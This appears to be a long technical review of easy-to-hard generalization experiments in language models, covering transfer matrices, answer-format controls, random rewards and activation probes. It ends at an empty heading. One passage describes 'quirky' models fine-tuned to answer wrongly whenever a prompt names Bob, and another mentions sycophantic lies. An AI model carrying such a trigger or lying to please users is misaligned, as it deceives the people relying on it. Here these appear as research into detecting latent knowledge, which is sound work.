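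Kordi and colleagues left the diagonal of their matrices blank because the training and test questions there would have been identical. They report an average final training accuracy of 0.84, but that covers only questions the models had already seen. The published matrices don't show how much a model improves on new questions from its own training tier, so they can't be used to calculate SGR.

The gap matters most for ARC. A near-zero row could mean that a skill learned on one tier failed to carry over, or that the models learned nothing from the 117 questions in a tier. Kordi and colleagues accepted the second explanation for two other benchmarks, which they moved to an appendix. The models showed no meaningful sign of learning from those benchmarks, which had fewer than 55 questions per tier, and ARC's tiers are only about twice as large.

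Ding and colleagues did make a same-tier comparison on new questions, keeping training and test questions separate. They divided the training questions into seven difficulty tiers and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition mathematics and GSM8K, and a small GPT-2 model on chess puzzles. In all three cases, gains were largest when the training and test questions were of similar difficulty, though in chess the gains spread further to other difficulties. This supports Kordi and colleagues' finding that matching training difficulty to test difficulty helps.

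However, Ding and colleagues measured gains from a different baseline, a model trained on the same number of questions of random difficulty. A negative value in their map means training on a tier did worse than training on this mixture, though the model may still have improved on its untrained score. The ridge's exact width is uncertain because they used a single mixed run as the baseline, unless they stated otherwise, and drew the map by interpolating between seven trained models.

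Small test tiers are another problem for Kordi and colleagues. The table gives the approximate number of updates per run and the margin of error on a change in accuracy. The margin assumes that training changes whether one answer in five is correct.

| Benchmark | Questions per tier | Updates per run | Answers in the training data | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 76 | 50 | Short answer | 10 |
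| ARC | 117 | 75 | Option letter | 8 |
| GSM8K | 132 | 85 | Worked solution | 8 |
| MATH | 132 | 85 | Worked solution, often written by a model | 8 |
| BBH | 525 | 330 | Option letter or short answer | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,203 | 755 | Option letter | 2.5 |

A change of five points in a single cell could easily be noise on the first four benchmarks. Kordi and colleagues also fixed every random seed at 42 and report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much a second run would differ. A pattern across many cells and seven models is much stronger evidence than one cell, but weaker than the number of cells suggests, because all the cells in a row depend on one training run. The decline on MMLU-Pro and the losses on BBH are the most trustworthy results because those two benchmarks have large tiers.

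### What the training answers contained

A model can learn a method from its training questions only if the answers show one. In the appendices by Kordi and colleagues, the example answers for GSM8K and MATH are worked solutions, but those for the other four benchmarks are only an option letter or a few words. A physics question followed by the letter D teaches a model which option is right but not how to find it. The weak transfer on MMLU-Pro and BBH therefore came from training on answers without worked solutions. Worked solutions might have led to more transfer, since transfer on GSM8K was moderate, but the Llama models mostly showed no transfer even when trained on them.

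When Kordi and colleagues first trained models on the MATH dataset's own answers or solutions, every model's accuracy fell well below its level before training. To avoid this, they sampled many attempts from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the correct ones instead. The questions were the same, so the losses must have come from how the official answers were written. Kordi and colleagues describe no such substitution for the other benchmarks, so part of any loss there could have the same cause.

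The fix may also have created a new difference between tiers. A model can supply a correct solution only to a problem it sometimes solves, so problems it never solved presumably kept their official solutions. Most of those problems would be in the hardest tiers. If so, hard training on MATH included more of the official solutions, which had already proved harmful.

The BBH results have at least two other possible explanations. First, the hard and easy tiers may contain different tasks as well as different levels of difficulty. Second, Kordi and colleagues put questions in the hardest tier if most models get them wrong, and models often do so by choosing the same tempting option. Training on such questions rewards a model for avoiding the option it would normally choose. That option is usually correct on easy questions, so the same habit would lower the model's score on them. This would be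 a shortcut specific to the hard tier, although nobody has tested whether the models learned it.

### Why the results differ

The two groups disagree partly because they report different measures. Suppose a model answers 60% of hard questions correctly before training, 61% after easy training and 61.2% after hard training. SGR is 1/1.2, or 83%, which Hase and colleagues would count as strong transfer. Kordi and colleagues would report +1 in the easy-to-hard cell, leave the diagonal blank, and see almost no transfer. This may have happened with ARC, where easy and hard examples gave Llama 2 70B nearly the same gain, while the newer models gained almost nothing from any tier.

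The models also differed greatly before the experiments began. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B scored 4.8% with a prompt that asked it to think step by step, and 56.2% after reading eight solved problems. Eight problems can't have taught it arithmetic, so most of that rise must come from knowing what kind of reply to give. With a gap of 51 points, easy training could fall ten points short of hard training and SGR would still be 80%. Instruction-tuned models have already been trained to answer questions, so further training has less to elicit and more that it could damage. The contrast isn't exact, because Hase and colleagues included a chat model in their extra experiments.

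More training can mean more questions, more updates, or more parameters that are free to change. Kordi and colleagues used fewer questions per tier for ARC, GSM8K, MATH and MuSR than the 160 that Hase and colleagues trained on. But Kordi and colleagues made about 50 to 755 updates instead of 12, and each update changed the entire model. That leaves far more opportunity to overwrite something useful for another tier, which examples in a prompt can't do.

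Kordi and colleagues give more weight to the explanation that tiers based on human measures overlap in model difficulty. This is plausible, and their ten narrow tiers also let them test wider gaps. But Hase and colleagues repeated some of their own experiments with tiers based on the loss of smaller models, and SGR stayed high. The change from human to model difficulty therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, unless it matters only when the tiers are as narrow as a tenth of the data.

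No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared by October 2026, but several experiments from this year vary one of these factors. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied the difficulty and number of training problems for two Qwen mathematics models, measuring difficulty by the length of the worked solution. Performance was best at an intermediate difficulty, and easy data stopped helping sooner than hard data as the training set grew. If the same holds elsewhere, easy and hard training will give about equal results with a few examples and increasingly different results with more, so SGR would be high at the scale Hase and colleagues used and lower in larger training runs. In a companion experiment on synthetic arithmetic problems, stronger base models benefited from a wider range of difficulties.

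The training method also affects how much carries over. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* compared training methods on 802 easier tasks. Only plain fine-tuning, the method closest to what Kordi and colleagues did, failed to carry over to harder tasks, and reinforcement learning generalized best. In the same experiments, transfer was close to zero or negative when the tasks kept the same underlying procedure but were represented differently, for instance as code. Training had improved something that harder tasks shared, but not a procedure the model could use however the task was represented.

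*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a smaller model writes its own attempts and a stronger one corrects them. Here too, the model learned from text in its own style. Training on grade-school problems and training on extremely hard ones led to similar conclusions. Both were of some use, but generally less than a broader mixture. The training method is a likely cause of the disagreement, but each of these experiments changes several things at once, so they don't measure how much of the disagreement it explains.

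A decisive experiment would not be very expensive. It would use the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model and sort the same questions into tiers twice, by school grade and by model errors. Both versions would train on each tier in separate runs of 12 updates and several hundred. A fifth of every tier would be held out so that each model could also be tested on the tier it trained on. If transfer collapsed only for the instruction-tuned version, the baseline would be the main cause, and difficulty would have little to do with it.

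### What each result rules out

Comparisons within a column can rule out some explanations even without the diagonal. On MMLU-Pro, every tier has the same kind of multiple-choice question and one-letter answer. If training had taught only that format, a test tier should gain equally from nearby and distant training tiers. Kordi and colleagues found larger gains from nearby tiers, so neither format learning alone nor a single skill that serves all difficulty levels equally can explain the result. Several narrower skills could explain it, and so could a mixture of subjects that changes from tier to tier.

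The BBH losses narrow the explanations further, because eliciting a skill, teaching one, or fixing an answer format should not make the model worse on other tiers. None of these can be the whole explanation, which leaves tier-specific shortcuts or forgetting, including damage from the style of the answers. Someone could separate these by training on correct solutions that the model wrote itself, as Kordi and colleagues did with MATH, instead of BBH's bare answers. The answer style would be the cause if the losses vanished, and a shortcut would become more likely if they remained. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image classifier. After training on hard examples, it gained 7 points on the kind of picture it was trained on and lost 14 on artistic renditions, though that test changed the style of the pictures and not their difficulty.

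A failure to transfer from hard problems to easy ones would most damage the shared-skill explanation on GSM8K, where longer problems contain the steps of shorter ones. The evidence there is mixed. Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but Llama models showed no transfer on most tiers, and each test tier had only 132 questions. Hase and colleagues found that hard examples helped less than easy ones on easier GSM8K problems but were still far better than no examples. This result would fit tiers that share a skill, or at least a way of setting out answers. The near-zero changes on ARC rule out none of the four forms, because without a diagonal we can't tell whether there was anything to transfer.

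The results from Hase and colleagues most strongly rule out teaching as the explanation for the gain. Ten examples in a prompt change no parameters, and a 3rd-grade science question contains no college physics, so the model must already have had the knowledge it used. Teaching is also unlikely in the runs that trained a small add-on, because the add-on was updated only twelve times. The ARC results also rule out a shortcut that works only on easy questions, because hard questions gained just as much from easy examples. The StrategyQA interval is too wide to rule out any explanation.

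A high SGR does not rule out format learning. The drop from 74% to 57% is slight evidence against format learning, because 3rd-grade and 8th-grade questions in ARC have the same layout, but the drop is only about nine answers.

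## Checking whether the gain comes from answer format

A shared answer format can explain a high SGR just as well as a shared skill can. Three comparison runs help tell these explanations apart. Each run repeats the easy training with one change, then tests the model on the same hard questions.

| Comparison run | What it keeps from easy training | What it changes | What a smaller gain would mean |
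|---|---|---|---|
| Format-only arm | Layout, kind of answer, number of examples | The questions become trivial | Real questions contributed something besides layout |
| Shuffled labels | Questions, layout, mix of answers | Each question gets another question's answer | Correct answers mattered |
| Same content, another format | Questions and correct answers | The form of the answer | Part of the gain depended on the training format |

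### The format-only arm

In the invented case, the untrained model scores 40% on hard questions, easy training takes it to 52% and hard training to 54%. Now train a third copy on 1,000 trivial problems of the "Ann has one apple and buys one more" kind, with the answers laid out exactly as in the easy set. Suppose it scores 50%. Ten of the 12 points from easy training then required no practice on real problems. To find the SGR above format, put the format-only score, F, in place of the untrained model's score:

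(E − F) / (H − F) = (52 − 50) / (54 − 50) = 50%

The uncorrected figure was 86%. The same correction can be made using shares. If training on trivial questions produces a share f of the gain from hard training (here 10/14, or 71%), the SGR above format is (SGR − f)/(1 − f). With published results, this formula can be used to work out how large a format effect would have to be to change the conclusion.

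The corrected ratio is sensitive to small changes because it now divides by four points instead of 14. On a 600-question test, six more right answers for the format-only arm would lower it from 50% to 33%, and six fewer would raise it to 60%. It is therefore more honest to report the result as "two points out of four".

The ten format points could still include some skill. A second marking program that accepts a right answer anywhere in the reply can separate the two without new training. Suppose the untrained model scores 47% under this program and the format-only arm scores 50%. Seven of the ten points then came from answers that were already right but in the wrong place. The other three came from replies that used to be wrong, so the format examples also elicited some skill.

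The trivial questions should match the easy set in number, answer length and mix of answers. The model should already get nearly all of them right, or they will teach it more than the answer format. They should also cover the same subject. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* replaced the questions in a prompt's examples with random sentences from unrelated text and kept the possible answers. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. A science test therefore needs trivial science questions, such as whether ice is colder than steam. Otherwise the trivial questions differ from the real ones in both subject and difficulty, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

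### What trivial questions did for Llama 2 and Mixtral

Hase and colleagues ran a control of this kind on two of their datasets. For MMLU, the trivial questions had four options, and one asked which of cheese, apple, carrot and bread is usually yellow. For StrategyQA, they were yes-or-no questions, such as whether you can use a broom to sweep the floor. ChatGPT wrote 50 questions for MMLU and 40 for StrategyQA. Each prompt contained ten or eight of them, without written reasoning, and the results are averages over five prompts.

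Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B and Mixtral on hard questions after giving them trivial, easy or hard examples. In three of four comparisons, the best set of examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin. Every set had the same format, so they concluded that format alone is not enough to explain the gain.

Choosing the winner after seeing the scores makes it easier to reach significance. If three sets of examples were equally good, the gap between the best and the worst would pass an ordinary 5% test about 12% of the time. But passing three times out of four by luck would still be rare, so even allowing for multiple testing, the content of the examples very probably mattered.

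This evidence supports only the modest claim that some prompts in a given format work better than others. That could be true even if trivial questions accounted for ten of every 12 points gained, because the argument rests on the spread between prompts and not on the trivial prompt's share of the gain. The trivial questions were also about household objects, while the MMLU questions were about science and mathematics, so subject could explain part of any difference.

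The control also covers the setting where answer format can contribute least to the gain. For these prompts, Hase and colleagues took the option that the model gave the highest probability as its answer, instead of searching a written reply. An untrained model therefore can't lose marks by putting its answer in the wrong place.

Surprisingly, hard StrategyQA examples did not help Llama 2 70B on hard questions at all. These examples had the right format, so this is the clearest evidence in the control that format isn't sufficient. It is equally strong evidence against the explanation that Hase and colleagues prefer, in which examples elicit a skill regardless of difficulty, because hard examples should then have elicited it too. A bare "yes" after a question that combines four or five facts may convey too little about what the task involves. The result could also be due to chance, since a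 test of about 430 questions has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points. The failure seems limited to prompts without reasoning. With written reasoning, SGR on this dataset was 72%, which is only possible if hard examples helped.

### Baselines that fail on format

A format-only arm would be most informative on GSM8K, which the published control doesn't include. Llama 2 70B scored 4.8% on GSM8K with no examples and 56.2% with eight, but the examples weren't the only difference between the prompts. The prompt without examples contained a skeleton solution with bracketed placeholders for the steps and the answer, followed by "Now you try!" The eight-example prompt contained real solutions that ended with "So the answer is" and a number. The marking program required an exact match, and the model could easily have copied the brackets or ended its answer in a way the program couldn't read.

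Hase and colleagues don't attribute the 4.8% to format, and some of the failures may have been arithmetic mistakes. But their SGR of 79% on hard GSM8K problems depends on this baseline. If trivial word problems produced half of the gain from hard examples, the SGR measured from that higher baseline would be 58%. If they produced three quarters of the gain, it would be 16%.

An easier precaution is to test the untrained model in several formats and use the best score as the baseline. *Reasoning or Memorization?* did this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model did much better on MATH-500 without the chat template, the markers that wrap a question as a turn in a conversation, and using that higher score as the baseline removed much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes the Qwen mathematics models as so sensitive to prompt format that changing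 it shifts their baselines substantially.

The format effect in Lyu's science example was not unusual among the smaller models. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each with a version from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions from other subjects came from format. The figure was 77% when language models read the replies instead. The result also depends heavily on the marking program. On the replies from the science example, one program reported a gain of 30.6 points, while other public programs reported a gain of 1.0 or a loss of 1.8. On mathematics problems, where both versions already put 96% or 97% of their readable answers in the box, programs that read only the box found almost no format gain. The effect varies too much to assume a typical size, so researchers have to check their own replies.

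Du and colleagues (2026), whose work Lyu summarizes, studied a case closer to easy-to-hard transfer. They trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school problems and found that the gain that carried over to MATH-500's competition problems was mostly in format. Accuracy rose far more when they counted only answers in the trained format than when they graded leniently. This is the most direct evidence that a gain in format can be mistaken for easy-to-hard transfer, though it comes from reinforcement learning and may not apply to examples in a prompt.

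### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels keeps the real questions but breaks the connection between each question and its answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* tested a very similar change, replacing correct labels with random ones, on 26 datasets with 16 examples in the prompt and six language models, each used in two ways. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and by only 1.7 points on average for multiple-choice questions. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted answers in the ordinary way.

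The exceptions include a set of financial phrases, on which random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. A later study by Kim and colleagues (2022) also found that systematically reversing the labels substantially reduced performance. The earlier experiments covered only classification and multiple-choice questions. For worked solutions, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found that giving each example another problem's reasoning hurt a lot, while wrong equations hurt less than one might expect. Shuffling whole solutions therefore removes the reasoning's relevance to the question as well as its correctness.

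If shuffled labels work as well as correct ones, the model didn't learn the task from the answers, or a shortcut that depends on which answer goes with which question. The gain could still come from either format or elicitation, because real questions could call up a skill even when paired with wrong answers. The format-only arm is needed to distinguish these two explanations.

Shuffled labels are a less reliable check in longer fine-tuning. Suppose the 1,000 easy questions each have four options and random answers. The best way to fit them is to give every letter a 25% chance whatever the question. With enough updates, the score on hard questions will drift from 40% toward 25%, even though the model has learned the format perfectly. Shuffled labels are informative in prompts and very short training runs, but trivial questions with correct answers are safer in long runs.

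### Random rewards

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart to shuffled labels is a random reward. The original experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by Shao and colleagues (2025), also included a format-only reward, which gave the model credit for putting anything in an answer box. According to Lyu, this raised the MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, compared with 21.4 for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones. Random rewards therefore produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards, but only 50% after subtracting the format-only gain from both, (21.4 − 13.8)/(29.1 − 13.8).

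Boxing the answer can't explain the other 7.6 points. The training method may amplify the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, an explanation that *Checking the Checkers* attributes to Shao and colleagues. The model may also be recalling answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, it answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2% on a newer benchmark. The researchers then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen before. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged it.

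Recall doesn't fully explain the gains either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems, using partly trained versions of another model, OLMo-2. It also tested a more extreme version of the format-only arm, replacing the training questions with random tokens (fragments of text). When the prompt kept an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

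A format-only arm can thus gain 48 points without any practice problems. The instruction is to reason as well as to follow a layout, so the format seems to elicit a skill here. According to the paper, the explanation could also be shallower, such as a more reliable way of choosing the next word.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a method can produce a large gain in its best run without producing gains reliably. In the OLMo-2 experiments with real questions, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve late versions of the model. With reinforcement learning, the format-only arm should therefore be run several times, because F could vary widely from one run to the next.

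The arm's result also applies only to the model tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained two OLMo-2 versions on identical replies with identical random rewards. The version with slightly more pretraining gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the earlier one.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed a general form of the idea behind these controls, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. In support, Zhou and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples was enough to produce a capable assistant. If the hypothesis is right, easy examples should work about as well as hard ones, because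 both show the format and the model already has the ability.

Later tests support only part of this hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) varied the number of fine-tuning examples. A handful was enough to teach models the style of answers to mathematics and multi-step questions, but accuracy kept rising with more examples. Wang and Heckel's (2026) results fit the hypothesis better. According to Lyu, they let every model, including the base models, adapt to a benchmark's format and kind of question before the test, and the gap between fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared. But the models adapted through reinforcement learning, which could have elicited skills in the base models as well as teaching them the format.

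This suggests that a gain in easy-to-hard transfer is more likely to come from learning the answer format if it appears after ten examples and then stops growing than if it is still growing after a thousand.

### The same problems in another format

The last comparison keeps the questions and correct answers but changes the form of the answer. In the invented case, the researcher could turn the 1,000 easy problems into multiple-choice questions, train on those, and test on hard problems that still require a written number. If the model scores 51%, nearly all of the original gain remains. If it scores 42%, most of the gain depended on using the same format in training and testing, and the remaining two points would match the two left in the format-only arm. The 42% could be too low, though, because a model newly trained to answer in letters may do so even when the test requires a number.

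In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) made hard problems easier by changing their format. They collected mathematics problems that a small Qwen3 model had failed in all 64 attempts, and rewrote each one with four options, with ten options, or with part of the answer filled in. For example, if the answer was 101, the model might see a 1 followed by two blanks. The model always had to give the full answer, not just an option letter. With four options, accuracy rose from zero to 33.8%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

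Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on correct solutions to the rewritten problems and tested it on the originals. It solved 11.1% of the originals after training on problems with four options, 15.5% with ten options, and 18.9% with partly filled answers. Training on the easier forms did carry over to the harder one, and the form closest to the original carried over best.

But these were the same problems with the same answers, so the model could have remembered some of them. On 192 hard problems that were not in the training set, fine-tuning on partly filled answers raised accuracy from zero to only 4.3% for Qwen and 2.5% for a small Llama model, or about eight and five problems respectively. Chen and colleagues' full method used reinforcement learning, started each problem with four options, and moved it to a harder form once the model got at least half its attempts right. It reached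 10.1% for Qwen and 8.6% for Llama, compared with 6.4% and zero for reinforcement learning on the original problems alone.

Better answer placement probably doesn't explain these gains, because Qwen would have had to reach the right answer many times without putting it where the marking program could find it. It is less clear whether format explains the gains on other benchmarks, because the reward included a small bonus for boxing the answer and no comparison run rewarded format alone to measure its effect.

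Using several formats seems to have mattered. On a separate set of olympiad problems, the Qwen model scored 15.7% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the four-option format gave 14.8%, on partly filled answers 16.2%, and on both together 18.4%. A model trained on only one format may learn patterns specific to it, while examples in mixed formats mainly share the mathematics. The evidence is weak, since the best result is only about 12 problems above the score before fine-tuning. Adding the original format to either of the other two also lowered the score to below 13%, which that explanation doesn't predict.

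### Formats that belong to one tier

Format learning can look like a shared skill only when the difficulty tiers use the same format. If each tier has its own, format learning looks like a failure to transfer, and a researcher may mistake it for a tier-specific shortcut. Kordi's group found that the official solutions to MATH problems lowered every model's accuracy, which shows how much harm an unsuitable style can do.

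Suppose the easy questions in a new experiment have one-line answers and the hard ones have long worked solutions. The untrained model scores 40% on the hard questions. Easy training raises this to 46%, and hard training raises it to 54%. SGR is 43%, which suggests that less than half of the useful learning carries over. The researcher then runs two format-only arms. Training on trivial questions raises the score to 43% with one-line answers and to 51% with long solutions. The real easy and hard questions therefore each add three points beyond the effect of their format. Format accounts for the whole eight-point difference between easy and hard training, and the easy questions were otherwise as useful as the hard ones.

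The researcher can test this by rewriting both sets of answers in one format and training again. If the explanation is right, the eight-point difference should nearly vanish. Option letters, units and the position of the final answer are easy to standardize. Length is harder, because a trivial question with an eight-step solution still gives the model practice at carrying out eight steps in a row, which may be the skill that the hard questions require.

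## Probing whether easy and hard questions use the same internal features

Format controls change the training data and compare the resulting answers. Another approach is to check whether the same pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, marks right answers to both easy and hard questions. Hase and colleagues suggest that such a pattern could explain their results, because training on easy questions may encourage a model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness that stays the same across subjects and difficulty levels. They take this idea from *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark (2023). Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, can test part of this explanation.

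### From activations to an answer

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 2 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. To build a probe for multiple-choice questions, Hase and colleagues paired each question with one candidate answer at a time, ran the model on the text, and recorded the activations at the answer's last token. They joined the lists from the middle and last layers end to end into one vector, z, with 16,384 numbers. A question with four options gives four vectors.

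The probe is a vector of weights, w, of the same length. Its score for an option is w·z, which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. For fitting, the scores become probabilities:

p(option j) = exp(w·z_j) / Σ_k exp(w·z_k)

For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first option a probability of 61%. The fitting program adjusts w to make the correct options in the training questions more probable, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The probe's answer to a new question is the option with the highest score. The language model's own parameters stay fixed.

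With 160 training questions from all difficulty levels, this method raised accuracy from 85.9% to 89.5% on ARC, from 48.3% to 53.0% on MMLU, and from 62.4% to 68.8% on StrategyQA. These gains are 55% to 84% as large as those from solved examples in the prompt without written reasoning. Because the model itself didn't change, its activations must already have contained the information that separated right options from wrong ones.

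Hase and colleagues also compared probes trained on easy and hard questions at equal labeling cost, assuming that a hard question costs twice as much to label. The easy-trained probe did better on hard test questions more often than not. This suggests a good deal of transfer, but the easy-trained probe also had twice as many training examples. Hase and colleagues include probes in their general claim of high SGR, but their breakdown by method names only prompts and the trained add-on as methods for which it stayed high.

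### Testing a probe across tiers

A cross-tier test trains a separate probe on each difficulty tier and tests it on every tier, as in a transfer matrix. The diagonal matters here too, because the probe trained and tested on hard questions shows how much a weighted sum can extract from hard-question activations at all.

| Easy-trained probe on hard questions | Hard-trained probe on hard questions | Interpretation |
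|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | One direction separates right from wrong answers on both tiers |
| Near chance | Good | The information is there, but the easy-trained probe missed it |
| Near chance | Near chance | A weighted sum can't extract the information, so the test doesn't show whether the tiers share anything |

The second result could occur even if the tiers share a feature, because the probe may have picked up something specific to its training tier. Suppose that only two activations matter. The first is 1 for a correct option and 0 for a wrong one. The second is 2 when the option repeats a word from the question and 0 otherwise. On easy questions, the correct option always repeats a word and the wrong options never do, so the activations are (1, 2) for the correct option and (0, 0) for the others. Either activation alone would identify the correct option, but the penalty on large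 weights makes the fit use both, with weights in proportion to their sizes, (1, 2).

On hard questions, a tempting wrong option repeats the word and the correct one doesn't. The correct option scores 1 and the wrong one scores 4, so the probe fails even though the activation for correctness identifies the correct option perfectly on both tiers. Training a third probe on easy and hard questions together would reveal that this activation works on both, because the repeated word would no longer predict the answer and the weight would shift to correctness.

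*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on narrow data can miss a general truth direction that exists in the model. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statements worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, which showed that a general direction existed. The domains differed in the kind of truth, not in difficulty, but the same check would work for difficulty tiers.

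Comparing the probes' weights is less informative than comparing their predictions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on different tasks and found poor transfer between them. Most pairs of weight vectors were also near-orthogonal, which the paper defines as a cosine similarity below 0.5. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. This cutoff is generous because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A researcher comparing tiers should also train two probes on separate halves of the same tier. If those have a cosine of only 0.4, a cosine of 0.35 between tiers is little evidence that difficulty changes the probe's direction.

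### Directions for truth

A truth direction is a single set of weights that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth directions in Llama 2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Their preferred method subtracts the average activations of false statements from those of true ones, so it needs no fitting program. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy, even though the two subjects have little in common beyond including both true and false statements.

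The truth probes might have detected how likely the text was rather than whether it was true. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on some statements containing "not", for which the false version is often the more probable text. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability.

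Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way a truth direction could arise. In their data, statements tend to appear with others of the same truth value, so telling true from false helps a model predict the next words. Their small model first memorized individual facts and only later separated true from false along a direction. If large models learn the same way, a truth direction may not cover facts a model has barely learned, which would include many of the hard ones.

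Marks and Tegmark chose statements their models were very likely to understand, so their results support transfer across subjects and sentence structures but don't show whether it extends across difficulty levels.

### Models fine-tuned to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the easiest 25% of Alice's questions, using the correct answers as labels, and tested them on the hardest 25% of Bob's.

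Mallen and colleagues measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On hard questions, a probe trained to predict Bob's own answers had an AUROC of 0.53, which served as the floor. A probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87, which served as the ceiling. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When they trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's without restricting the difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%. The drop from 89% to 75% is a rough measure of the difficulty gap's effect.

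Recovery ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging the sentiment of reviews. But on questions about capitals and book authors, the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor and ceiling were almost equal. Dividing by the small gap between them gave recoveries of −103% and −276%, the same problem that makes SGR unstable.

These results are the best evidence that a probe trained on easy questions can work on hard ones, but they come from unusual models. Fine-tuning had already taught every model to judge statements of this exact kind, not just easy ones, so it may have created the shared direction that the probes found. Mallen and colleagues also report that most of their difficulty measures predicted the models' performance only modestly, and that city population didn't predict it. In arithmetic, harder questions had larger numbers, not more steps.

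### Questions that take more steps

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the number of steps and used models with no such fine-tuning. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Some statements gave the location of one city, and others gave the number of cities on a list that were in a given country, all based on the same geographical facts. A second series had equations with one, two or three operations, half of them with wrong results.

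Probes trained on single facts worked well on negated and paired facts, but their performance dropped sharply on statements that required counting. In the clearest comparison, which tested probes on lists of five cities, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 and one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The probe trained on the easier lists reached only 22% of the other probe's margin above chance. With 600 test statements, the margin of error on each score is at most about 0.05, so the difference isn't noise.

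A two-city statement doesn't really require counting, however. To check "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", the model can confirm two separate facts. The layers where probes succeeded suggest that it does this. Probes could separate true from false two-city statements in the early to middle layers, as with plain facts, but could separate five-city statements only in later layers, as with arithmetic. The model seems to solve the two tiers differently, even though they look like an easier and a harder version of one task. This is close to what we would expect to see inside a model that uses a tier-specific shortcut.

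The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Probes trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation equations, but the same probes averaged 0.96 on simple facts about cities when the model was prompted to judge correctness. Most likely, the model hadn't computed the longer equation's result by the last token, which left little for a probe to detect. With one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on them. The model might have computed the result if it had written out its steps, but Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' own answers.

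Together, the two studies suggest that probes carry over better to larger numbers than to longer chains of steps. That would fit a model that represents correctness in one way but can't reliably determine it in a single pass for long problems. The difference in fine-tuning could also explain the pattern.

The choice of layer can reverse a result. In layers 4 to 10, Poulis and colleagues' probe for single facts scored near zero on negated facts, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers it ranked them correctly. Mallen and colleagues found that in later layers, probes sometimes tracked the model's output instead of the truth. They chose the earliest layer at which the probe's margin above chance on its training tier was at least 95% of its highest value. Once the activations are saved, running the whole cross-tier test at every layer takes little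 compute and shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of layer.

### How models represent difficulty

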